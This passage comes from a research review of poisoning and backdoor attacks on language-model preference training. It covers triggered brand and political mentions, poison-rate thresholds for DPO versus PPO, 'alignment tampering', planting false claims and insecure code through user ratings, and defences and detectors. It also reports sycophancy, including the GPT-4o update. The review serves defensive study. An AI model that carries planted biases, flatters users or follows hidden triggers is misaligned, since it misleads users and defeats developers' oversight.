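The 0.5% figure is also less alarming than it looks, because a reward model with 42.5% accuracy prefers the wrong reply in 57.5% of triggered pairs, only slightly more often than chance. Its scores would probably push the policy only weakly in the attacker's direction.

Unlike an untriggered bias, a triggered attack also depends on the trigger appearing in the PPO prompts. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts for PPO. If the PPO prompts come from somewhere else, the trigger may never appear in the policy's training, and the backdoor would probably stay in the reward model.

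### Whether DPO is easier to poison than PPO

DPO trains the policy directly on the poisoned pairs, so one might expect it to need less poison. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for DPO, while PPO required at least 4%. The experiments used the same dataset and the same kind of false labels as Rando and Tramèr.

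The two results are not directly comparable, however. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run PPO themselves but took that figure from Rando and Tramèr, who actually report 5%, or 3% under easier conditions. Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned pairs at random, whereas the 0.5% result depends on pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues selected using a model they had already trained on the clean data. The most useful pairs also differed between models, so an attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train would gain less from selecting them.

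Attacking DPO took less poison than attacking PPO mainly because the poisoned pairs were selected rather than picked at random. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a LLaMA-2 model's triggered replies from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the model averaged 2.26 with 0.5% random poison, no higher than with 0.1% (2.30). Selected pairs at 0.5% raised the average to 3.42, which random pairs matched only at 4% (3.43). With random poison, DPO therefore needed roughly as much as PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that a similar selection gave Rando and Tramèr almost no benefit against PPO, and suspect that PPO's two-stage training makes it more robust to carefully chosen poison.

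Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared DPO and PPO using random poison. With clean supervised fine-tuning data, DPO on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a 100% success rate at a poison rate of 2%, while poisoning the reward model and then running PPO had no meaningful effect even at 5%. The PPO attack worked once they also poisoned the fine-tuning data. When they poisoned only the fine-tuning data, PPO with a clean reward model removed almost all of the poison's effect.

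This is better evidence that DPO is easier to poison than PPO, but it raises doubt about the 5% figure for PPO. Rando and Tramèr's main runs also included poison in the fine-tuning data. They state that the attack works without it, but Sanderson and colleagues did not find that it does. The two teams used different models and measures of success, so the disagreement is unresolved.

*Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that attacks on LLaMA-3-8B during fine-tuning had success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples carried the poison, even though the trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples stayed the same. A poison-rate threshold measured on one random draw of examples could therefore shift considerably with another draw.

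The amount of data an attacker must poison also depends on the behaviour they want. Pathmanathan and colleagues estimate that making a model harmful in general without a trigger may require corrupting as much as 25% of the data, even when the attacker chooses which pairs to corrupt. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* promoted entities without a trigger at poison rates below 5%. The rates probably differ because a preference for harmful replies, unlike a preference for Coca-Cola, conflicts with every correctly labelled safety pair.

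### Triggered mentions of brands and political subjects

In PoisonBench, the DPO experiment mentioned earlier, Fu and colleagues used a trigger to promote named targets. The task, which they called content injection, had four targets: Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration. In each poisoned pair, the prompt contained the trigger, the chosen reply named the target, and the rejected reply was unchanged.

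The trigger was a common short sentence. A secret trigger suits attackers who want to misuse a model themselves, but an advertiser needs ordinary users to activate the trigger without knowing it.

The 3% poison rate corresponded to about 4,800 of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. In the original data, only 38 chosen replies named Starbucks and 278 named Trump, so the planted mentions far outnumbered the natural ones. The 22 models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters.

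Two scores measured the result:

attack success = f(trigger) − f(clean)

stealth = 1 − | f(no trigger) − f(clean) |

Here f(trigger) and f(no trigger) are the poisoned model's mention rates with and without the trigger, and f(clean) is the mention rate of a model trained the same way on clean data. The table summarises attack success in percentage points, with means, medians and counts calculated from the individual models' results.

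| Target | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Models above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 4.0 | 15.8 | 0.4 | 77.4 | 4 of 22 |
| Trump | 19.6 | 30.6 | 1.3 | 95.9 | 5 of 22 |
| Starbucks | 18.4 | 33.7 | 0.4 | 97.5 | 7 of 22 |
| Immigration | 31.6 | 35.2 | 0.1 | 82.3 | 7 of 22 |

Qwen-1.5-14B had the highest average attack success over the four targets, at 81.90. (The paper's text gives 81.34, which is that average multiplied by the stealth score.) Success varied widely between targets even for a single model. Llama-2-7B scored 95.9 for Trump and 94.9 for Starbucks, but only 4.3 for Tesla.

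Mean attack success for Starbucks was about twice that for Tesla and slightly above that for Trump. But clean models named Starbucks in no more than 3 of 8,552 test replies, Tesla in 2 to 10 and Trump in 18 to 38. The averages therefore don't support Fu and colleagues' suggestion that the differences between targets may be related to how often a clean model mentions each one.

Attack success also depended heavily on the trigger. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers with Tesla as the target, attack success on Llama-3-8B ranged from about 5 to 97. The trigger used in the main experiment scored 5.6, among the lowest for this model. Qwen-1.5-14B was more susceptible than Llama-3-8B to six of the triggers and less susceptible to the other two. A low score in the main results is therefore poor evidence that a model resists such attacks in general.

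Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average attack success rose unevenly from 8.0 at 0.5 billion parameters to 78.3 at 14 billion, then fell to 54.0 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, it fell from 66.9 at 7 billion to 12.0 at 13 billion. Yi-1.5 was hardly affected at either size tested. The experiment included no models above 32 billion parameters, so its results don't cover the largest current models.

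### How well the trigger hid the mentions

Most stealth scores were above 98. Fu and colleagues conclude that triggers can control a model's behaviour effectively, which is true of the most susceptible models. With Starbucks as the target, Qwen-2.5-14B had an attack success of 72.1 and a stealth score of 99.99, so it almost never mentioned Starbucks without the trigger.

But the score can also hide a large relative change, because clean models rarely mention these targets. Phi-2 scored 99.15 for Tesla. A clean Phi-2 named Tesla in 3 of the 8,552 test replies, and the scores imply that the poisoned one did so in about 76 without the trigger and about 114 with it. The attack mostly produced a weak tendency to mention Tesla whether or not the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger would still find a 25-fold increase in mentions by comparing the poisoned model with a clean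 one.

The trigger worked worst in Llama-2-13B, which had a stealth score of 83.8 for Starbucks. About 16% of its replies named the company without the trigger and about 25% with it.

Strong attacks could also make replies worse. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 replies to triggered prompts against the replies that human raters had chosen in HH-RLHF. A clean Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of comparisons on helpfulness, but the version poisoned to mention Trump won only 26%. Phi-2, which barely learned the attack, did not get worse. An attacker who wants users to keep relying on the model may therefore prefer a weaker effect.

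All these measures concern how often a model names the target. Fu and colleagues examined tone by running a sentiment classifier on the replies that named the target. For Llama-3-8B, the classifier labelled 68% of the replies naming Starbucks as positive and 5% as negative. For immigration, it labelled 27% as positive, 60% as neutral and 13% as negative.

The attack was not designed to produce a particular tone, and the classifier judged the whole reply rather than its attitude to the target, so a cheerful answer about holiday plans that happened to mention Starbucks would count as positive. Fu and colleagues also give no comparable figures for clean models, which named the targets too rarely to provide much of a baseline. PoisonBench is good evidence that an attack can raise the mention rate, but it leaves the effect on conditional sentiment largely open.

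### How the effect grows with the poison rate

For three of the models, Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate between 0.01% and 5% and fitted the formula

log f = a · r + b

where f is the mention rate, r is the poison rate and both are fractions. They call the relation log-linear because the logarithm of the mention rate rises in a straight line with the poison rate. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41. Each additional percentage point of poison then multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. The formula gives a mention rate of 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a poison rate of 1%, 1.1% at 2% and 4.5% at 3%. The rate measured in the main experiment, at 3%, was about 5.7%.

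By Fu and colleagues' own formula, a poison rate of 0.1% would raise Llama-3-8B's mention rate for Tesla only from 0.06% to 0.07%, because exponential growth from a tiny starting value is slow at first. This counts against their inference that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially.

The formula also fails at higher poison rates, even though its fits have R² values (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) between 0.71 and 0.99. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, it predicts a mention rate of 189% at a poison rate of 3%, where the main experiment measured about 86%. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it predicts 6.5%, where the measured rate was 65%. A developer could not safely use the formula to decide how much poison is tolerable.

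By contrast, Rando and Tramèr's reward model lost accuracy on triggered pairs mostly at the start, with about two-thirds of the total loss coming from the first 0.5% of poison and further poison adding less and less. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but their results would fit a model learning to rank replies as the attacker wants before it often writes such replies itself.

### Triggers that were not in the poisoned data

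A backdoor can respond to more than the exact trigger used in training. Fu and colleagues tested this with a second attack, which made replies less helpful or less truthful instead of inserting a name. The triggers were years stated in the prompt. The poisoned pairs used 2024 and 2025, and the clean pairs used 2022 and 2023.

Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and about 27 for the poisoned ones. Among years that had not appeared in training, it was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, but stayed at 63 for 2020 and 2021. The model had evidently learned to respond to later years in general. Version numbers gave a similar pattern, though the effect on Llama-3-8B was smaller.

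Rewording the trigger sentence from the main experiment weakened the attack much more. The original sentence reduced Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 48 points, while six paraphrases reduced it by 2 to 19. An auditor who guesses roughly what the trigger is might therefore still see a faint effect. Fu and colleagues did not repeat either test with brands or political subjects, so it is uncertain whether triggered mentions generalise in the same way.

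They also call the results with years a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave differently once deployed. This goes further than the evidence, because the training data explicitly paired later years with worse replies, and a model could learn that pattern without any notion of training or deployment.

### What DPO results can show about a reward model

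PoisonBench's attacks used DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Fu and colleagues also tried four alternatives that do the same, with broadly similar results.

The results still have some bearing on reward models. DPO's loss has the same Bradley-Terry form as a reward model's, so a reward model could probably learn the same preferences that DPO learns from a set of pairs.

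PoisonBench's results can't show how much higher a separate reward model would score replies with the mentions, or whether it would detect the mentions in the policy's own writing. They also don't show whether PPO or best-of-N would pass the preference on. Unlike DPO, both methods need the policy to produce a mention first, and a clean model names Starbucks in only 3 of 8,552 replies, which leaves very little to reinforce. A high PoisonBench score may therefore overstate the danger to a developer who uses a separate reward model with clean fine-tuning data.

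### A later test with a negative view of AI

In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* adapted the PoisonBench procedure for the DPO experiment described earlier, on negative views of AI. Prompts about AI triggered the behavior, so AI was both the trigger and the target, as in the entity backdoors discussed later under auditing. Success depended on the tone of the reply, which makes the test more relevant to planted sentiment than one that counts names.

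Poisoning 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs, more than three times the rate in PoisonBench, raised the attack's success rate from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the same study, attacks through supervised fine-tuning on other tasks succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases at poison rates between 2% and 10%.

These low figures are consistent with PoisonBench. Success depends on the model, the trigger and the target behaviour, and the later experiment used a different trigger and target behaviour. In PoisonBench, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 77.7 for Starbucks but only 3.8 for Tesla and 1.7 for Trump, so a result of 7% is within the range already seen for a very similar model. The later experiment ran each configuration only once, but it does show that a high poison rate doesn't guarantee success.

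The models had nevertheless learned the preference in the poisoned training pairs. After DPO, Pythia assigned a higher probability to the reply with the negative view in 98.7% of those pairs, up from 6.5% before. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* offers a possible explanation. DPO rewards a larger gap between the chosen and rejected replies, and the gap can grow without the chosen reply becoming likely. For example, if training halves the probability of the chosen reply and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the ratio of chosen to rejected rises fivefold and the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to write the chosen reply. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the wanted reply.

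PoisonBench provides some support for this explanation. When Fu and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model by imitation, average attack success for the planted mentions rose from 3.6 to 86.4 for Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 for Llama-3-8B.

The success rates may also be low because the models partly memorised the training pairs without learning a general preference for negative views of AI. The 98.7% and 99.6% come from those training pairs, while the success rates come from new prompts. Comparing the probabilities of paired replies to new prompts would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include this test.

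The distinction matters for reward models because they only rank replies and don't write them. If the preference did generalise and the difficulty was in writing the replies, the same pairs could thoroughly corrupt a separate reward model while barely changing a policy trained on them with DPO. A developer who ran DPO on the data and saw little effect could not then conclude that a reward model trained on it was clean.

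## Brand promotion amplified by a model's own training samples

In the attacks described so far, someone added preference pairs or falsified labels. A reward model can also learn to favour a brand from honest labels, because marking a reply as better also rewards any brand it recommends. Developers often collect preference pairs by sampling replies from the policy they are about to train, so if that policy's better replies promote a company, training can make it promote the company more. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering, since the model in training influences the data meant to correct it.

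The mechanism requires only a correlation between bias and quality, with no intention on the model's part, even though the name suggests a scheming model. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built this correlation into their policies, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They add that an attacker could create it by manipulating training data.

### How correct labels can reward a bias

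Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse the general problem mathematically. They divide the features of a reply into those that determine its quality and spurious ones, which do not affect what raters prefer but accompany the preferred replies in the data. They study a simplified version of DPO in which a weighted sum of these features determines how probable a reply is. A spurious feature can gain weight because it occurs more often in chosen replies than in rejected ones, or because it correlates with the quality features and receives some of the weight that belongs to them.

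Brand mentions make a simple example. For each preference pair, let d be 1 if only the chosen reply mentions the brand, −1 if only the rejected reply does, and 0 otherwise. If the mentions are uncorrelated with quality, the result reduces to

weight on the brand = (2/β) · average(d) / average(d²)

Suppose 5% of pairs mention the brand only in the chosen reply, and none mention it only in the rejected reply. Both averages are then 0.05, and their ratio is 1. The ratio is still 1 if the share of pairs drops to 0.5%. If 3% of pairs mention the brand only in the chosen reply and 2% only in the rejected reply, the ratio falls to 0.2. The weight therefore depends on how one-sided the mentions are, and hardly at all on their number.

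The formula assumes unlimited data and small score differences, so a real model trained briefly on a few such pairs would learn less. But it helps explain why a small, consistent batch of poisoned pairs can work. It also explains one of Moya and colleagues' main conclusions, that collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove the bias. More pairs of the same kind leave both averages unchanged. A reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, so the argument should apply to reward models too.

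### The keyword experiment

The main experiment by Hahm and colleagues used the keyword "AI" instead of a brand. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of reply when a prompt contained a trigger, a common two-word phrase. One kind was accurate and safe and repeated the keyword, while the other was unhelpful or harmful and did not contain it. They call the resulting model a tampering policy. In this experiment, a reply counts as biased if it contains the keyword.

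GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's replies to each prompt on helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and similar criteria. Its instructions did not favour the keyword, but in 41.2% of the resulting preference pairs the chosen reply was biased and the rejected one was not. The reverse was true in 0.12% of pairs.

Human raters made similar choices, so the bias in the labels was not peculiar to GPT-4.1. Twenty crowd workers picked the best and worst of four replies to each of 1,000 prompts. In 36.1% of the usable cases, they picked a biased reply as best and an unbiased one as worst. They did the reverse in 1.3%.

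Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for PPO and best-of-N. They also ran DPO directly on the pairs. The table shows the share of biased replies before and after, for the main experiment and some variations on it.

| Tampering policy | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
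| Llama-3.1-8B | Best-of-16 | 24.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no trigger | Best-of-16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, small quality gap | Best-of-16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |

During PPO, the policy moved from harmful answers to helpful and safe ones, and its win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 rose along with its bias rate. A developer who tracked only the win rate would therefore have considered the training run successful.

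Best-of-16 had a smaller effect because it can only choose among replies that the policy already writes. If biased replies had made up 20% of the samples on every prompt and had always won, best-of-16 would have selected one for about 97% of prompts. It actually did so for 60%, so the biased replies were probably concentrated on some prompts, as expected with a trigger. In the version without a trigger, biased replies were spread more evenly, and best-of-16 selected one for close to 100% of prompts.

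PPO and DPO change the policy's weights, so they can make it use the keyword on prompts where it rarely did before. The KL penalty also restrained PPO very little, because its weight β was 0.001. At that value, the exact solution given in the first section multiplies the odds of a reply by e¹⁰⁰⁰ for each extra point of reward, so a rise to 100% doesn't mean that the reward model strongly favoured the keyword.

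Hahm and colleagues measured that preference separately by having GPT-4.1-mini write two replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. The replies were as alike as possible, except that one repeated the keyword. The reward model scored the reply with the repeated keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs. The average score was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it.

Among the tampering policy's own replies, the biased ones averaged 6.57 and the others −1.91. This gap of about 8.5 points was 14 times the gap between the matched replies. Most of the advantage that drove the amplification therefore came from the difference in quality, and the reward model's learned preference for the keyword added comparatively little.

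### Brands, propaganda and the link to quality

When the experiment was repeated with nine other biases, best-of-N amplified all of them. Three were forms of propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), three promoted brands (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three concerned goals that an AI system might pursue for itself, such as staying in operation.

The preference pairs for the brands were about as one-sided as those for the keyword. The chosen reply alone named Tesla in 37.0% of pairs, Nike in 39.1% and Coca-Cola in 38.7%, while the rejected reply alone named the brand in at most 0.16%. GPT-4.1 had no instruction to favour any of the companies, and it preferred the promotional replies because the alternatives were worse.

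The brand results are limited evidence about sentiment. Hahm and colleagues trained the policies to promote each company, and no policy learned to criticise one. They counted a reply as biased if it contained the company's name, so they measured how often replies mentioned the company. They also tested the brands only with best-of-N, which doesn't change the policy's weights.

Hahm and colleagues also trained two tampering policies, one whose biased replies were only slightly better than its unbiased ones, and another whose biased and unbiased replies were about equally good. Best-of-16 sampling still tripled the first policy's bias rate, from 11.0% to 33.2%, but did not increase the second's.

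The preference pairs explain the difference. When biased replies were slightly better, only the chosen reply was biased in 22.6% of pairs and only the rejected one in 0.7%. Without that advantage, the figures were 5.7% and 9.2%, so GPT-4.1 somewhat more often chose the reply without the needless keyword. The control pairs therefore slightly favored unbiased replies, but they still support the claim that the reward model learned to favor the keyword because it appeared in better replies. A slight advantage was enough because a ranking doesn't record how much better the chosen reply is.

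In the main experiment, the quality gap between promotional and other replies was much wider than a developer would normally face. Few companies begin preference training with a model that usually gives harmful advice when it isn't promoting something. The version in which promotional replies had only a slight advantage is a better guide to ordinary training, although its replies were also often poor or risky.

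### Why a clean reward model may still select the bias

Hahm and colleagues found that using a reward model trained elsewhere did not prevent the problem. They tested four published reward models, Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM, none of which had been trained on the tampering policy's replies. In the matched pairs, these models scored the biased reply higher only 12.9% to 30.3% of the time, so they usually penalized the repeated keyword. Best-of-N with any of the four still selected more biased replies as N grew.

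Skywork-Reward, for example, scored replies with the keyword about 4.5 points lower on average in the matched pairs (3.18 versus 7.70). On the tampering policy's own replies, it gave the biased ones an average of −6.34 and the others −37.4. The biased replies' quality advantage outweighed the keyword penalty, so they scored 31 points higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this effect. Let p be the share of a policy's replies to a prompt that have some trait, such as naming a brand. For the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty, they prove that

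change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over replies with the trait, m₀ is the same average over replies without it, and Z is the average over all replies. The trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. A similar result holds for best-of-N, where each reply's rank by reward replaces the exponential.

The result is the same whether m₁ rises because a corrupted reward model rewards the brand itself or because an uncorrupted one rewards the good writing that accompanies the brand. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the replies have the trait and approaches zero when almost none do, which fits the observation in *Best-of-Venom* that attacks on rare mentions were less reliable.

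The exponential also gives great weight to a few very high scores. Under strong optimisation, a brand can spread because the best replies that mention it score exceptionally well, even if replies that mention it score lower on average than other replies.

This is compatible with the more hopeful result for clean reward models in *Best-of-Venom*, where the planted remarks were mostly irrelevant to the question. The tampering policy instead put its keyword into its best replies, so a reward model that scored replies on helpfulness would tend to select them.

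Shapira and colleagues also found a comparable effect that nobody had planted. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with published reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had a higher average score. Best-of-N sampling increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

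Reward models in public use thus contain accidental preferences strong enough for selection to amplify. However, Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to raters who like agreement for its own sake, whereas alignment tampering requires raters who choose biased responses only because they are better written. Their result doesn't show that ordinary models write better when they mention a company.

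### A biased reward model and a clean policy

The tampering policy already linked bias to quality, so its results can't show what a corrupted reward model does alone. Hahm and colleagues therefore trained two clean policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 10,000 ordinary conversations. They checked these policies by running best-of-N with SARM, one of the independent reward models. Replies with the keyword were evidently no better than the others, since their share of the selected replies fell slightly as N rose from 4 to 16, from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama.

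Hahm and colleagues then trained new reward models on the tampering policy's preference pairs and ran PPO on the clean policies. At the point in training with the highest win rate, the share of replies containing the keyword had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama.

This is the closest available test of how a corrupted reward model alone affects what a policy talks about. *Best-of-Venom* also put planted replies in the fine-tuning data, PoisonBench used no separate reward model, and *RLHFPoison* changed the length of replies rather than their content. Here the policies started with no planted bias, so the reward model was the only deliberate source of it.

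The effect was small compared with the 100% reached by the tampering policy, and small for such heavily biased data. About 41% of the pairs favoured the keyword, roughly nine times the poison rate *Best-of-Venom* used on HH-RLHF. The Llama result rose by only 4 percentage points. The reported comparison with an independent reward model used best-of-N rather than PPO, so part of the rise could come from PPO itself, for example if longer or more detailed replies happened to mention AI more often.

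The bias rate and the win rate rose together during training, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama, where 1 would mean that they always rose together. A developer who chose the best-performing version would therefore tend to get one of the more biased ones. Longer training might also have increased the bias, since the reported bias figures come from the point with the best win rate, not the point with the highest bias.

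The experiment measured the use of a keyword, not sentiment. The word "AI" is also an easy target, because the clean policies already used it in a tenth of their replies. Most company names appear far less often. PPO multiplied the odds of the keyword by about 2.5 for Qwen. The same multiplier would raise the highest clean rate for Starbucks in PoisonBench from 3 in 8,552 replies to about 7, so unprompted advertising would still be very rare.

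Hahm and colleagues also tested how many biased pairs a reward model needs to amplify a bias. They mixed ordinary HH-RLHF data with pairs in which the chosen reply was biased and the rejected one was not. These pairs made up 0%, 3% or 5% of the total. At 5%, best-of-N amplified the bias about as much as with the original tampered dataset. An attacker who can add preference pairs could supply that share without controlling the policy, which would make the attack ordinary data poisoning rather than alignment tampering. The 5% is close to the 4.6% in *Best-of-Venom*, but it applies to best-of-N sampling, and Hahm and colleagues did not run PPO on the clean policies at that rate.

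### Defences that reduce the bias and the quality together

Researchers have designed several kinds of reward model to resist reward hacking, and Hahm and colleagues tried three of them on the tampering policy's data.

- InfoRM compresses its internal description of a reply, keeping information that predicts the preference label and discarding the rest.
- WARM trains several reward models from the same starting point and averages their weights.
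- RRM adds preference pairs in which the losing reply comes from a different prompt, so that incidental features appear more evenly among chosen and rejected replies.

Under PPO, the bias rate rose fastest with WARM, reaching 100%, and the win rate then passed 90%. InfoRM and RRM held the bias rate to at most 59% and 67%, but their win rates reached only 64% and 70%, respectively. Under best-of-N, bias and win rate rose almost identically for all three methods.

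In the matched pairs, InfoRM preferred the keyword 87.0% of the time and WARM 96.8%, both more than the ordinary reward model's 76.9%. This makes sense because InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict the label, and the keyword was an excellent predictor. WARM averages the weights of several models, which removes errors that differ between them, but all of its models learned from the same one-sided pairs. Only RRM changed the pairs. In its enlarged dataset, 10.3% of pairs had only the chosen reply biased and 4.1% had only the rejected reply biased, and its preference for the keyword fell to 62.6%.

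Iterative RLHF eventually suppressed the bias. In each round, Hahm and colleagues sampled four replies to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added the resulting pairs to the earlier ones. They then trained a new reward model on all of them and restarted reinforcement learning from the original policy. The second and third rounds amplified the bias about as much as the first. In the fourth round it grew more slowly, and in the fifth it grew very little, but the win rate also improved more slowly.

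The defence worked because the earlier policies had become heavily biased. When both replies in a pair contain the keyword, the pair does not train the reward model to favour it. The share of such pairs rose from 3.1% in the first round to 64.5% in the fifth, while the share in which only the chosen reply was biased fell from 41.2% to 16.9%. If a policy mentioned a brand in one reply out of ten, few pairs would contain the brand in both replies, and retraining would probably leave most of its bias in place.

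Some of the trade-off between bias and quality follows from Hahm and colleagues' design, though they regard it as a limit of current defences. The tampering policy had learned to write badly whenever it left out the keyword, so a defence that discouraged the keyword also discouraged most of the policy's good replies. In a policy that could write equally well without the bias, removing the bias should reduce quality less.

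They conclude that changing the reward model alone isn't enough, and that developers need to separate quality from the unwanted behaviour when they generate replies, label them or train on them. One way is tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose. It adds pairs of equally good replies that differ in a spurious feature and marks them as ties. In the earlier formula, these ties increase the denominator of the ratio without changing the numerator, so the weight on the feature shrinks. They report that the method reduced language models' reliance on spurious features without lowering accuracy on familiar data, but they did not study brand promotion. A developer would also need enough ties that differ in mentions of the promoted company, which is difficult without knowing which company to suspect.

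The same difficulty applies to the correction that Shapira and colleagues derive. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every reply with the unwanted trait, just large enough to stop training from increasing the trait. In the notation used here, the penalty is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ ≤ m₀. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test how well it preserves quality in practice. A simple search could detect a brand's name, but detecting unduly favourable treatment would require a much less certain judgement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

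### Looking for two kinds of reply

Hahm and colleagues also propose a way to detect a tampering policy without knowing its bias. When the trigger is present, the policy writes two distinct kinds of reply, and the reward model scores one kind much higher. The method checks for this split in the replies' internal representations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it reads a text.

For each prompt, they sampled 512 replies and labelled half as high-reward and half as low-reward. They used 256 of the replies to find the direction in the representations that best separated the two labels, then projected the other 256 onto it. If the policy writes one broad kind of reply, the projected values should form a single hump. Two humps suggest two kinds. The dip test measures how unlikely the observed shape would be if the underlying distribution had only one hump.

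At a strict threshold, the detector flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one, so it distinguished the two policies well. It was less reliable at identifying which prompts contained the trigger. Its AUROC was 0.74, so it rated a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger as more suspicious than one without it 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

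Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%, but this appears to be the share of flagged prompts that lacked the trigger, since they also report that 44% of flags were correct. With 50 flags, that makes 22 correct and 28 false. The detector found 56% of the triggered prompts, so there must have been about 39 of them, leaving about 161 without the trigger. The false positive rate usually means the share of untriggered prompts that were flagged, which would be about 17% here, although more than half of the flags were still false alarms.

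The flagged prompts also contained a weak clue to the trigger, which was their most frequent two-word phrase. It occurred 28 times, but "of the" occurred 27 times, so an auditor would need to compare these counts with those in ordinary prompts to notice anything unusual.

False alarms arise partly because a reward model separates good replies from bad ones even when no bias is present. Missed detections would matter more for brand promotion. The tampering policy's two kinds of reply differed sharply in safety and helpfulness as well as in the keyword. Replies that differ only in how warmly they describe a company would probably form a single hump, so the detector would miss them.

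## False preferences from users, annotators and training platforms

Except for alignment tampering, which works with honest labels, the attacks described so far need someone to supply false ones. *Best-of-Venom* and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* assume that an attacker publishes them in a dataset and waits for a developer to use it. False labels can also come from the users and paid annotators whose preferences a developer collects, or from an outside platform that runs the training. A user chooses the prompt and the rating, an annotator often controls only the label, and a platform can change anything it handles.

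### Ratings from ordinary users

Chat products let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers train on these ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this. Their attacker chooses the prompts and ratings but can't write the replies, and so has to get the model to produce the wanted statement before giving it a thumbs-up.

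The experiment used simulated ratings and did not attack a live product. It trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, about 200 of them poisoned. The updated model was then tested without the attacker's prompts, so the results show what every other user would have received.

The attacker first tried to make the model accept a made-up animal as real. When the model had to choose between the false claim and a correct statement, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% may mean only that the model had become unsure. The result was clearer for invented financial news about well-known entities, where the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

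The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, of which up to 40% were poisoned, it gave the same answers as before the attack about both the animal and the financial news. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of its answers contained the poisoned content. Attackers who can edit the dataset have much more influence over free text than those with only a user's access. When Hillel and colleagues placed false answers directly in the training data, about 200 such examples out of 2,000 were enough to produce the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers.

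Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 poisoned examples, the user's ratings led the model to write a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model toward something it already tends to write is easier than teaching it a new claim. If so, it may be easier to make a model use warmer language about a familiar company than to teach it a false fact about that company, but they did not test sentiment.

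They also found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the invented financial news 73% of the time. They attribute this to ordinary feedback doing little to cancel a consistent false signal, as with the small batches of poisoned pairs in *Best-of-Venom*.

None of this training used a separate reward model. The main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains the policy directly on single replies marked good or bad. In a check with DPO, the model chose the false claim about 11% of the time. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, though 11% is far below 51%. They did not test whether a policy would learn the claim from a reward model trained on the same ratings.

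The attack also assumes that the developer accepts hundreds of similar ratings from one account. A limit on each user's contributions might stop it, but the experiments did not include one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings seem to have partly caused a deployed system to change its behaviour, although nobody attacked it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

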